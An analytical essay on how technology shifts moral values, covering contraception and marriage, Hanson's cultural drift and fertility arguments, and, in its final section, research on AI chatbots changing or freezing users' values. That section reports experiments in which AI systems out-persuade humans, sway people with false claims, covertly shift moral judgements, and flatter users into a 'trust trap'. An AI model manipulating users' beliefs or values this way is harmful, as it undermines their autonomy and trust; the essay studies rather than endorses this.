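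Goldin and Katz found that college graduates were about 2 percentage points less likely to marry before 23 if they came from a state where minors could get the pill by 18, and about 3 points less likely if they could get it by 17. These effects amount to between a quarter and somewhat over a third of the fall in early marriage between graduates born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s. Women's careers changed at the same time, and their share of first-year law students rose from 10 per cent in 1970 to 36 per cent in 1980. Goldin and Katz argue that the pill made long training less risky, since a woman no longer had to choose between abstinence and the risk of a pregnancy that would end it. Their evidence on careers is weaker than their evidence on marriage because it compares women born in different years across the whole country, and feminism and new laws against discrimination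 were affecting the same women.

In *Power of the pill or power of abortion?* (2012), the economist Caitlin Myers challenged the finding about marriage. She checked statutes, court rulings and newspapers, and disagreed with Goldin and Katz about when teenagers gained access to the pill in 27 states. She also accounted for when minors could consent to an abortion, which Goldin and Katz had not done. Minors often gained that right at about the same time as access to the pill. With both corrections, the pill had little or no effect on early marriage or motherhood. Legal abortion reduced the share of women marrying before 19 by 4.1 percentage points, or by 5.5 points where minors could consent to it. Most of the reduction was in marriages that would have followed an unplanned pregnancy. The published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), reaches the same conclusion.

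She argues that the pill made pregnancy less likely for each sexually active teenager, but that many more teenagers became sexually active, so the number of pregnancies hardly changed. She accepts that the pill contributed to the sexual revolution. Her recoding of the laws is more thorough than the original coding, which is a good reason to prefer her account of early marriage.

If abortion law caused the delay in marriage, the pill is a weaker example of change without argument. People fought over abortion openly, in legislatures and in court, and much of the fight was about morality, so argument would have had a part in the delay. The pill would then account mainly for the change in sexual behaviour.

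Neither study measured what anyone thought was right. If a woman had always wanted to be a lawyer and could now risk the training, the pill had changed her circumstances without changing her values. Showing that the pill changed values also requires explaining how a contraceptive could make people less ashamed.

### How parents teach shame

In 1900, about 6 per cent of American women had had premarital sex by age 19, compared with about 75 per cent a century later. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner offer an explanation for this change in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (2014).

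In their economic model, a young woman weighs the pleasure of sex against the chance of pregnancy, the hardship of a birth outside marriage and the shame she would feel. Her parents want her to do well. They can bring her up to feel more shame, but this takes time and effort, so they stop when the further reduction in risk is no longer worth the effort.

Better contraception makes shame less useful. Goldin and Katz put the yearly chance of pregnancy in typical use at 12 per cent with condoms and 3 per cent with the pill. If parents worried only about pregnancy, and their daughter would otherwise have relied on condoms, the pill would remove three-quarters of the risk that shame was meant to prevent. They would instil less shame, and their daughter would be more likely to have sex. Churches and governments would also have less reason to preach chastity if they did so partly to avoid having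 to support children born outside marriage. The model also implies that richer parents instil more shame, because their daughters have more to lose.

The model shows how shame could decline without anyone deciding that the old morality was mistaken. It doesn't establish that contraception was the main cause. Higher wages for women or more generous welfare payments would also make a birth outside marriage less costly, and parents in the model would respond the same way.

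### Other ways technology changes morals

John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), distinguish six ways in which technology alters moral beliefs and practices. Each is listed here with an example:

- It adds options. Once hospitals had ventilators, families and doctors had to decide when to switch them off.
- It changes the cost of a choice. The pill lowered the risk of sex before marriage.
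- It makes new relationships possible. People form friendships online with others they have never met, and may come to feel obligations to them.
- It changes what people expect of each other within a relationship. Mobile phones have made a slow reply seem rude.
- It shifts power within a relationship. The plough gave men an advantage in producing food.
- It changes how people see things. An ultrasound picture encourages expectant parents to think of a fetus as their child.

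One technology can work in several of these ways. For example, the pill also gave women more control over pregnancy, which shifted power between them and their partners. The taxonomy helps identify possible effects, but it doesn't predict which will prevail or whether the result will be an improvement.

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris argues more boldly, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), that each way of capturing energy favours its own values, because societies whose values suit their economy do better than those whose values don't. Foragers own little that they can't carry, and they mostly value equality but tolerate a good deal of violence. Farming societies depend on organised labour and inherited land, and they accept the rule of kings and husbands. Societies that burn fossil fuels do better with educated, mobile workers, and they have turned against violence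 and most inherited rank.

The book prints replies from four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford thought the theory reflected the ideology of modern capitalism. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, doubted that such broad measurements could capture what life in these societies was like. The novelist Margaret Atwood asked what would happen to modern values if the civilisation supporting them collapsed. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people actually hold from the ones they ought to hold. Someone who values equality believes it is right, and she will find it hard to keep valuing it that way if she also believes it is only what an economy run on coal and oil requires.

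The plough study gives Morris some support, since it links a way of producing food to beliefs about men and women. But Morris puts hoe farmers and plough farmers in one category, and the study finds that their descendants differ, so his categories are too coarse for this case. American daughters of immigrants from ploughing countries also hold attitudes that the US economy doesn't require. If Morris is right about the general direction in which values change, the change can still take a very long time.

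### Losing a means and losing an end

People value some things as means and others for their own sake. A village that boils its drinking water loses nothing by stopping once it has clean pipes, unless the evening boiling has become an occasion that neighbours look forward to. For a moral norm that once helped people manage a problem, we can similarly ask whether the people who hold it would still want it if they knew the problem had gone for good.

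Boserup argues that the norm against women working outside the home grew out of a division of farm labour. The norm has no such use in office work, and it keeps women from jobs they may want. Its disappearance looks like what Buchanan and Powell call release from a surplus moral constraint. The norm may not have served everyone well even when people ploughed, since a division of labour can produce more grain and still leave wives dependent on their husbands. Some couples value having one parent at home for its own sake, but they can live that way without a rule that binds everyone else.

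The norm against sex before marriage is a harder case because it addressed more than the risk of pregnancy. Goldin and Katz describe engagement and going steady partly as ways for couples to secure a commitment before sex, and if the woman became pregnant, the couple usually married. They also cite a model by George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz in which contraception and legal abortion weaken the expectation of marriage. Women who use them benefit, but women who are unwilling or unable to do so are worse off, because they still risk pregnancy and can no longer count on marriage if it happens. The norm also limited the spread of sexually transmitted infections, which the pill does not prevent.

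Many people valued chastity for its own sake as well. In 1968 the Pope forbade Catholics to use the pill, although it was by then the most reliable way to avoid pregnancy short of abstinence or surgery. For a Catholic who shared his view, sex outside marriage was still wrong even when it carried less risk of pregnancy, and its spread was a loss by the standard of present values.

Parents can also teach a norm as a means to something else, and their children can come to value it for its own sake. In the model of Fernández-Villaverde and his colleagues, the parents' ultimate values never change. They want their daughter to do well, and they use shame to keep her safe. But shame won't deter her if she sees it as her parents' tool, so she has to feel that premarital sex itself is wrong. She may then value chastity for its own sake and hope that her own children will too. When the pill arrives,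 parents who want only safety no longer need shame and stop teaching it, so the norm she values begins to disappear.

Whether this is a loss by the standard of reflective endorsement depends on what she would think after learning why her parents taught her as they did. She might decide that what she took for a moral principle was only a precaution, and be glad that her granddaughter is free of it. She might also hold the value as firmly as before. The fading of the norm can therefore be a real loss for some people and a relief for others with the same upbringing, since they could reach different conclusions.

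A moral realist will ask whether sex before marriage was ever wrong in itself, which doesn't depend on how often condoms fail or how much effort it takes to teach shame. The plough is a reason not to trust the process by which technology changes values, because it moved attitudes away from sexual equality just as quietly as later technologies may have moved them back. Later generations mostly approve of the change, as they would of almost any values they were raised with. If values are judged by adaptive success, the verdict depends largely on whether people with the new values have enough children to replace themselves.

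## Falling birth rates and Robin Hanson's case against cultural drift

People in most rich countries now have too few children to replace themselves, which takes about 2.1 births per woman. In 2024 the figure was about 1.6 in the United States and 0.75 in South Korea. The United Nations puts the world average at about 2.2, down from about 5 in the 1960s, and more than half of all countries are below replacement.

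Robin Hanson regards low fertility as a symptom of cultural drift, the weakening of selection against harmful norms. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with a blogger named Ivan, he says he counted about half a dozen cultural trends that reduce fertility and wondered why they were all going the same way. He concluded that humanity had broken the process that used to get rid of bad norms.

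### Four conditions for cultural evolution

People copy behaviour from many people besides their two parents, so culture can change much faster than genes. Hanson still thinks of cultural change as literally natural selection, because some variants leave more copies than others. He pictures cultures as points scattered over a map. Cultures in one region of the map thrive, and those outside it shrink and die. The region moves as technology and circumstances change, and the points move as people make mistakes or try out reforms. With enough cultures, a few will be in the region even if nobody knows where it is, and those will grow and split until they have replaced the others.

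If there are only a few cultures, or if cultures face little penalty for maladaptive values, all of them can drift toward such values together. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that four conditions for avoiding this were favorable three centuries ago and are now unfavorable.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety among cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, and one culture shared by the world's elites |
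| Selection among them | War, famine and disease soon removed a culture that went wrong | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates take centuries to matter |
| Change in the environment | The world doubled in size about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in under twenty years |
| Change from within | People tried to live as their parents had | Activists set out to change norms, and become heroes if they succeed |

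The picture of 1700 is rough. The world's population about doubled between 1500 and 1800, so conditions were already changing faster than Hanson allows.

Hanson thinks technology and business practice are still evolving well. A firm can try a new way of keeping accounts, and if it works, competitors copy it. But nobody can try out a different marriage law alone. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, an October 2026 post, he argues that every feature of a culture has a minimum scale at which it can vary. Accounting can vary between firms, but the law on paying for organs can vary only between countries. Only Iran permits such payment, and other countries would have to be very impressed by its results before they copied it. Basic values and morals are the features most at risk, because people punish those who depart from them.

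His case also requires selection among whole cultures to matter more than improvement within each one. In support, he says that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats such as reefs and rivers, which hold many small species, than from large open ones. He also says that industries made up of many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. When Ivan asked how large the habitat effect was, Hanson called it substantial but said he would have to go back to the papers. The comparison with species is also loose, because a failing culture can survive by borrowing a neighbour's norm, while species can hardly exchange genes.

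The claim that one culture has taken over is also disputable. In the World Values Survey, countries' values have mostly moved further apart since 1981. Hanson could reply that the survey covers whole populations rather than elites, and forty years rather than three hundred. When Ivan mentioned that religious and conservative people have more children, Hanson answered that even ten distinct cultures would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands.

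His fourth condition concerns deliberate reform. *Why Modernist Value Changes?* describes how Western elites, and later nearly everyone, came to doubt inherited norms that earlier societies had accepted. Hanson attributes this partly to the prestige of science and engineering. Innovation had made those fields admired, so people in art, religion and politics began to prize it too, but they mostly lacked the data to tell which changes worked. He titled a post of 29 September 2026 *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. In *Five Slogans*, he advises experimenting freely with means and being conservative about ends.

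Hanson's advice would have counted against the British abolitionists, who set out to change a basic norm and were guided by religion rather than by what helped Britain compete. A Briton who followed it in 1787 would have left slavery alone, unless he already disapproved of slavery and saw abolition as a way to achieve one of his goals.

### Who inherits the future

*Five Slogans* dates the peak in the world's yearly births to 2016 and forecasts that population will start falling in about thirty years. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the start of the decline in the 2080s, about twice as far off. Hanson expects innovation to stop soon after the decline begins. He assumes that innovation has been roughly proportional to economic activity, and that new activity matters in proportion to how much it adds to total past activity. An economy that doubles every twenty years also doubles its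 total past activity every twenty years. If it began to halve every twenty years instead, all its future activity would only double that total once more.

The weakest part of this forecast may be its assumption that humans will keep doing the innovating. Hanson told Ivan that he once thought advanced AI would arrive within a century or so, but now expects a long delay. If AI systems take over much of research before the population peaks, innovation could continue despite a shortage of people.

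Some groups are still growing. The Amish, Protestants who live mostly in the United States and restrict their use of modern technology, number about 400,000. According to Hanson, they have doubled every twenty years for over a century, and the Haredim, strictly Orthodox Jews, are doubling as fast. At that rate there would be 10 billion Amish in about 290 years. Hanson compares them to the early Christians, who took over the Roman Empire by doubling every twenty years for three centuries. But the early Christians converted many adults, while the Amish grow almost entirely by having children.

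Hanson praises the Amish and Haredim as reliable people who keep promises and help their neighbours, but he fears they would not carry on things such as democracy, equality between the sexes and open intellectual inquiry. He suspects that other countries became liberal partly because liberal societies were the most successful, and that they will have less reason to stay liberal once innovation stops. Michael Huemer attributes this spread of liberalism to moral insight, so he would expect it to be more durable.

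### Selection and defection in one equation

A fertile group inherits the future only if its children stay. The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the two effects:

Change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a person's trait, w is the number of children that person has, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and their children's average trait. The first term is selection, which is positive when people with more of the trait have more children. The second term covers everything that makes children differ from their parents, including persuasion, schooling and rebellion.

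Suppose a minority makes up 1 per cent of a population. Its members have 2.5 children per person, or five per couple, and 85 per cent of those children stay in the group. Everyone else has 0.8 children per person, and nobody converts to the minority. Let z be 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, so the mean of z is the minority's share of the population.

- The average number of children is 0.01 × 2.5 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.817.
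- The covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × (2.5 − 0.8) = 0.01683. Dividing by 0.817 gives 0.0206, so selection adds 2.06 percentage points.
- Members' children average 0.85 on the trait, so Δz is −0.15 for members and zero for everyone else. The second term is 0.01 × 2.5 × (−0.15)/0.817 = −0.0046, so defection removes 0.46 points.

The minority's share rises by 1.60 percentage points, to 2.6 per cent. The next table continues the calculation, assuming that people who leave have as few children as the majority. It also compares the result with that for a group in which only half the children stay.

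| Generation | Share if 85% stay | Share if 50% stay |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 15.3% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 30.6% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 49.3% | 7.1% |

Neither group would become the whole population, because people who leave it keep replenishing the rest. If these rates held forever, the first group would level off at about 78 per cent of the population and the second at about 26 per cent.

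Amish figures are close to the 85 per cent case. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which compiles counts of the Amish, puts the share of children who join the church at about 85 per cent or more. Hanson's growth rate allows a rough check, because it excludes people who leave. A group that doubles every twenty years grows about 2.5-fold in a 27-year generation. If Amish women have six or seven children each, the group must be keeping between about 73 and 85 per cent of them. But the Amish are only about 0.005 per cent of the world's population, a much smaller share than the group in the example starts with. At the example's rates, they would need five or six generations to reach 1 per cent.

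Most moral change in recent centuries has come through the equation's second term. Slavery lost its defenders because people changed their minds or raised their children differently, and because other countries gave in to the British navy, not because slaveholders had too few heirs. Hanson's forecast is unusual because he expects the first term to dominate again, which requires fertile groups to keep resisting the kind of influence that has changed nearly everyone else.

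### Fertile groups change too

Ivan doubts that they will. He describes Israeli Jews as layers, from the Haredim through less strict believers to secular people, with each layer losing some of its children to the next. Many of his friends in San Francisco and New York come from large families but have few or no children. Until the nineteenth century, European cities lost more people to disease than they gained from births, and they lasted because people kept moving in from the countryside. He sees no reason why a culture with few children couldn't survive on recruits forever.

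The arithmetic supports him in the 50 per cent case, since leavers and their descendants would remain about three-quarters of the population. Hanson replies that this works only as long as there is a large, rich culture for people to join. Once that culture is gone, someone who leaves a strict sect just ends up in a less strict one, which needn't be inventive or open-minded.

How far the large culture would shrink is therefore crucial. In the 50 per cent case, the whole population falls to about 38 per cent of its starting size after seven generations and then begins to grow. For today's world, that would be about 3 billion people, as many as in 1960. That world was large and rich enough to attract recruits, but it was also young and growing. A population that had been shrinking for almost two centuries would have many more old people to support.

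The share of children who stay could also change in either direction. The Amish avoid owning cars partly to limit long-distance travel and mixing with outsiders. Keeping apart gets harder as farmland runs short and more of them work in shops and factories. They also rely on the society around them for hospitals, customers and defence. They lived without modern medicine in the past, but more of their children died.

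Even if the Amish did inherit the world, Hanson thinks they would trade more, grow rich and merge into another single culture, which would also drift. He opened a post of 15 October 2026, *Directed Culture Trials*, by warning that civilisations may keep rising and falling like this indefinitely. By this account, no set of values prevails permanently, and the Amish would lose theirs too.

### Whether "maladaptive" is a criticism

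A value is maladaptive if the people who hold it tend to dwindle or die out. A woman who has spent her life on research and has no children can agree that her values are maladaptive and still see nothing wrong with them, because she never held them for the sake of having descendants.

Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. That makes survival a precondition for other aims, as solvency is for a charity. But the values that spread most aren't necessarily the best, just as the richest charity doesn't necessarily do the most good. The reply also doesn't apply to people who care only about their own lives and their children's. Hanson told Ivan that he doesn't know what he can do for them.

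Hanson's case has more force for someone who wants equality between the sexes in 2300. She can't assume that good arguments will be enough if the people who accept them keep having too few children. But she doesn't have to have the children herself, because values can also be passed on to other people's children, as monks have done for centuries by recruiting other people's sons.

If adaptive success were the only standard, an Amish future would count as one, because selection would have replaced a failing culture with a thriving one. It alarms Hanson because he cares about what would be lost. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him saying that his culture's songs and stories bring tears to his eyes, although he can no longer be loyal to it. He uses the selection view to explain what is happening, but much of his distress comes from the loss view. He reconciles the two by giving up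 on saving everything. He accepts that our descendants, including AI ones, will differ from us, and advises people to choose the few values they care about most and combine them with whatever helps a culture survive. *Five Slogans* sums this up as "Survival Is A Package Deal".

Moral realists have a different objection, which is that moral truths don't depend on how many people believe them. If the sexes have equal moral standing, they would still have it after the last person who believed so had died childless. The size of Amish families is therefore no evidence for or against the equality of the sexes, and neither is the fact that people raised in an Amish world would approve of its values.

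Reflective endorsement supports Hanson on one point. In many rich countries, people say they want about two children but have fewer, and some of them would presumably endorse a society that made larger families easier. But this gap also suggests that much of the fall in births may not be value drift. A couple who want two children as much as their grandparents did, but who finish their education at 28 and can't afford a second bedroom, have different circumstances rather than different values. Hanson would answer that norms created many of those circumstances, including the norms of marrying late and giving each child a great deal of attention. Those norms could still serve a goal the grandparents shared, which was for their children to do well.

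### A trend with a direction

Random drift should make fertility rise in some countries and fall in others, but it has fallen almost everywhere. Hanson uses "drift" more broadly, to include predictable movement back towards habits that human nature favours and earlier selection had suppressed. *Staying Like Foragers* argues that foragers' habits come more naturally to people than farmers' do, and that weak selection has let culture slide back towards foragers' habits. Hanson sees this in the growth of leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and in the decline of religion, war and self-control.

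A return to forager attitudes explains the direction in which values have changed, but it doesn't explain low fertility well. Forager women have typically had about five or six children, so forager attitudes could produce South Korea's birth rate only if combined with something foragers lacked, such as reliable contraception or twenty years of schooling.

Another explanation is that selection on ideas is as strong as ever but no longer favours large families. An adult without children has more time to teach, write and campaign, so norms that discourage having children can spread through other people's children. Both explanations predict that culture will stop supporting reproduction, but they call for different remedies. If the problem is too little variety among cultures, founding more of them should help. If the problem is that ideas that compete with child-rearing spread especially well,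 new cultures will only give those ideas more places to spread, unless the new cultures isolate themselves.

Fertility may also recover. Birth rates in the United States rose from a low in the mid-1930s to a peak in 1957, and few people predicted this. Selection could raise fertility in the mainstream, without any sect, because Price's equation applies to the desire for children as much as to being Amish. People who strongly want children have more of them, and if they pass on that desire, through genes or upbringing, the average desire for children will rise.

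Hanson doubts that governments will speed this up. China's leaders know that low fertility is a problem and have unusual power over people's lives, yet he thinks they are doing far less than it would take. He told Ivan that curing low fertility would not solve the deeper problem, since culture would go wrong in other ways. That may be true, but low fertility is his clearest evidence that culture is going wrong. He also suspects that drift helps cause mental illness, drug addiction, overcomplicated law and excessive spending on schools and medicine, but each has many other possible causes.

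### Hanson's remedies

The old conditions would return if poverty, plague and war returned, or if the world broke up into closed communities, but Hanson rejects these options as terrible or infeasible. In *The End Of Culture*, he proposes replacing accidental variation and selection with deliberate steering. People would have to learn to manage cultures, perhaps starting with those of companies, then adopt more competent forms of government, and then come to value adaptation more than they do now. He thinks this last step would be the hardest.

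Others had wanted to steer culture before him. In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, a post of 26 October 2026, he discusses four books published between 1971 and 2019, the earliest and in his view the best by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. He complains that none of the four explains how to stop leaders from pretending to manage cultural evolution while serving themselves and their allies. He offers three mechanisms of his own:

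- Let profit-seeking firms run most areas of life, including government and the raising of children.
- Set up markets in which traders bet on how well a small group will survive and grow in the distant future. Reward its leaders when the estimate rises, and dismiss them when it falls.
- Govern large societies by futarchy, a system Hanson invented, in which people choose a goal and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve it.

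The first would create stronger incentives. Hanson told Ivan that for-profit orphanages would produce plenty of children if they could sell the children at 18, and acknowledged that laws against slavery prevent this. He prefers another remedy and says that most people hate this one, but he wants it included among the options. It would reverse the rejection of slavery, a change in values that hardly anyone now regards as a loss.

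Hanson prefers futarchy, but expects people to balk at making sacrifices for "preventing cultural drift". He would therefore give futarchy's prediction markets a goal that people might hold sacred and that a declining civilisation couldn't reach, such as having a million people living in space as soon as possible. He is wary of adding the survival of open inquiry as a second goal, because every extra goal makes the main one harder to achieve. He would gamble that the main goal won't require sacrificing open inquiry, although he says he values it more than anything else about his culture.

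Hanson also has milder proposals. *Cultural Scope* suggests having shared norms control fewer things, for example by relying less on prestige in medicine, law and universities, so that more behaviour could vary locally. He would also like ten or a hundred times as many new cults, perhaps subsidised, because very few become lasting cultures. A defender of present values could accept much of this, since it forces no one to join anything. But Hanson thinks a cult must be insular to last, keeping its children away from outsiders and their ideas. Ivan asked whether preserving variety would then mean giving up open inquiry. Hanson said this wasn't clear and would depend on which conditions the markets selected for change.

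## How AI systems already shift or freeze their users' values

An insular sect protects its values by controlling whom its members talk to. Most other people talk to whomever they like, and many now talk to AI chatbots every day. A chatbot could change its users' values by persuading them, or hold those values in place by learning what users already think and repeating it back to them.

Most of the evidence is about opinions, which can change while values stay the same. For example, one version of Parfit's nobleman still wanted to help the peasants but came to doubt that small plots would do so.

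### Changes of opinion

In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. Afterwards, 500 independent judges rated the posts, and the writers answered a survey about social media. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the views they reported in the survey.

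Later experiments mostly used conversation, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites two of them. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that brief dialogues with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that the language model GPT-4, when given basic demographic information about its debate opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4 per cent of the time.

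Salvi's human debaters were ordinary people working online. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer AI systems against people with a talent for persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then gave a new rating. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

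| Persuader | Average shift towards the position, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. They lost to the AI, and lost again after coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group.

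The AI systems seem to have won simply because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

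This suggests that the conversations mainly changed people's beliefs rather than their values. Someone who hears 37 claims about a policy hears a lot about its effects and much less about what she ought to care about. But participants didn't necessarily learn from the claims they heard, since false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and participants hardly noticed when a partner was making things up.

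Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance.

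A separate experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When participants received another bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. If the AI had made people value generosity more, some of the increase should have remained.

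A single conversation has little lasting effect, but a person who uses an assistant every day has hundreds of conversations a year. The experiments don't show whether the effects of these conversations add up.

### Moral judgements and ordinary use

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes closer to measuring values. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement and four others with a neutral chatbot. Each scenario states its facts, so a change in someone's judgement probably reflects more than new information about the world.

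The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions. The average shifts were between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations just after the conversations, and between 1.0 and 2.1 two weeks later. The neutral chatbot had no effect. Participants didn't realise that one chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found the two equally likeable and convincing.

These effects are very large, but the trial was very small, and results from small trials often overstate effects. The effects also grew, which is odd because those in the much larger policy experiments faded, though over months rather than weeks. The participants' views on punishment didn't change. We might expect someone who has really come to see an act as worse to want a harsher penalty for it, so perhaps people revised their verdicts on a few stories without changing their underlying values.

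All these experiments used an AI that somebody had set up to influence people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its assistant Claude, looked at real conversations. It found evidence that 0.048 per cent of them had distorted the user's picture of reality and 0.018 per cent had distorted the user's actions. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 48,000 and 18,000 conversations daily. The study found no conversation that had actually distorted the user's value judgements, but it did find some with a severe potential to do so.

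That last result is only mildly reassuring. Users may well tell Claude when they have sent an angry message on its advice, but they might never mention a slow change in their priorities, and no single conversation would show it.

### Models that learn from people who learn from models

AI companies train new models partly on what people write and on which answers they prefer. Some of those people will have taken their views from an earlier model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can entrench views that were already common, without anyone intending it.

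In their mathematical model, an AI system and a group of users all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps taking imperfect measurements of it. The AI combines the users' views and broadcasts the result. Each user then adds the result to her own evidence, mistakenly treating it as independent even though it already includes her view.

Whether the mistake matters depends on trust. A trust level of 1 means giving someone else's view as much weight as one's own. Suppose there are 100 users, the AI trusts each of them at 0.11, and each of them trusts the AI at 0.11. If every user starts with one unit of confidence, the AI collects 100 × 0.11 = 11 units, and each user gets back 11 × 0.11 = 1.21. She has gained confidence from an echo. The next time round, the echo grows by the same factor, and it soon drowns out any new measurements. If both trust levels are 0.09, she gets back only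 0.81, the echo dies away and everyone's estimate converges on the truth. In general, the loop runs away if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold the group has no chance of converging on exactly the right answer, though it could still end up close. In the model, the group's final belief is a weighted average of everyone's measurements, with most of the weight on the early ones, and the average of many people's early measurements may be nearly right. The threshold is also harder to reach than it looks for a very large group, because people may trust each member less as the group grows. Chatbots also learn from sources other than their users, and users sometimes check what they hear.

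Moral questions have no measurements that everyone accepts. If the model applies to them at all, it implies that a society could become very sure of whatever its members happened to believe when the loop began.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in about 840,000 real conversations from a website that offered access to the models behind ChatGPT. They extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They counted users' messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random from them tended to be far apart on the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

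Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend bent downwards at all three switches to a new model version for which the researchers had enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend on the date of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of diversity that the researchers tried were lower after updates, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

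The new versions had learned from more recent human writing, as the hypothesis requires. They may also have been better at some tasks and worse at others, which would change what people used them for. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. Even if the loop caused the drops, the data cover only which subjects people raised with a chatbot, and someone who stops asking it about religion may be just as devout.

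### Assistants that remember who you were

The loop in that model runs through a whole population. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, who work at Google DeepMind, modelled a loop between one person and a personal assistant that learns her values. Three things change from one step to the next:

- V, the user's values
- M, the assistant's picture of the user's values
- E, the values that would best suit the user's social environment

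Each is a point in a space of 60 dimensions, 40 for values that concern the whole society and 20 for those of the user's own community. Two rules update the user and the assistant:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + influence of friends + random exploration

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V − M)

The user learns from experience at rate w, which moves her towards E. The assistant updates its picture of her at rate λ. Because that picture is an average of her past values, the assistant's influence, α, pulls her back towards them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they assume that people trust an assistant more, and are more open to its influence, when it closely follows its picture of their values.

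By default, α and λ are 0.1, w is 0.05, and the environment moves 0.002 units per step. Without friends or random exploration, the user ends up trailing the environment by a constant distance:

lag = 0.002 × (α + λ) / (λ × w) = 0.002 × 0.2 / 0.005 = 0.08

With no influence from the assistant, the lag would be 0.04. The next table compares these cases with a more influential assistant. It also shows how long the user takes to make up half the distance after a sudden change in the environment, calculated by applying the two rules step by step.

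| Assistant's influence (α) | Lag behind steady change | Steps to make up half of a sudden change | Speed of social change if norms follow users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 14 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 25 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 80 | 1/7 |

The last column comes from an extension of the model in which the environment also responds to people. New technology, for example, pushes norms forward, but institutions wait for users whose values lag behind. The column shows how fast norms move relative to how fast technology alone would push them, assuming institutions respond to users as quickly as users learn from experience. Norms slow down, sometimes a great deal, but they stop completely only as λ approaches zero, when the assistant never revises its first impression of the user.

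Users have little reason to notice the lag. In the model, they rely on an assistant as long as its picture of their values matches their current values, whether or not those values suit the world. With the default settings, the mismatch is only 0.02, and users rely on the assistant 99.8 per cent of the time. When α is 0.5, the lag is three times as large, but users rely on the assistant just as often. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and they expect flattery to make it worse by hiding any mismatch.

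Under what they call static alignment, α stays the same. Under adaptive alignment, the assistant's influence weakens when the user has fallen behind and recovers once she has caught up. In their simulations of a sudden change, adaptive alignment helped most when the assistant also updated its picture of her faster. Otherwise, the assistant kept its old picture of her and pulled her back towards it when its influence returned.

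Faster updating has its own risks. The nobleman in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* wanted to bind his older self, and some users may likewise want an assistant that holds them to their ideals. An assistant can also mistake a temporary compromise for a change in values. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) agree that AI systems should adapt as values change, but note that people often compromise for a while and later return to their values. They describe an employee who values honesty but is told by her manager to withhold information from a client during a negotiation. An assistant that updated too quickly might conclude that she no longer minds deceiving people.

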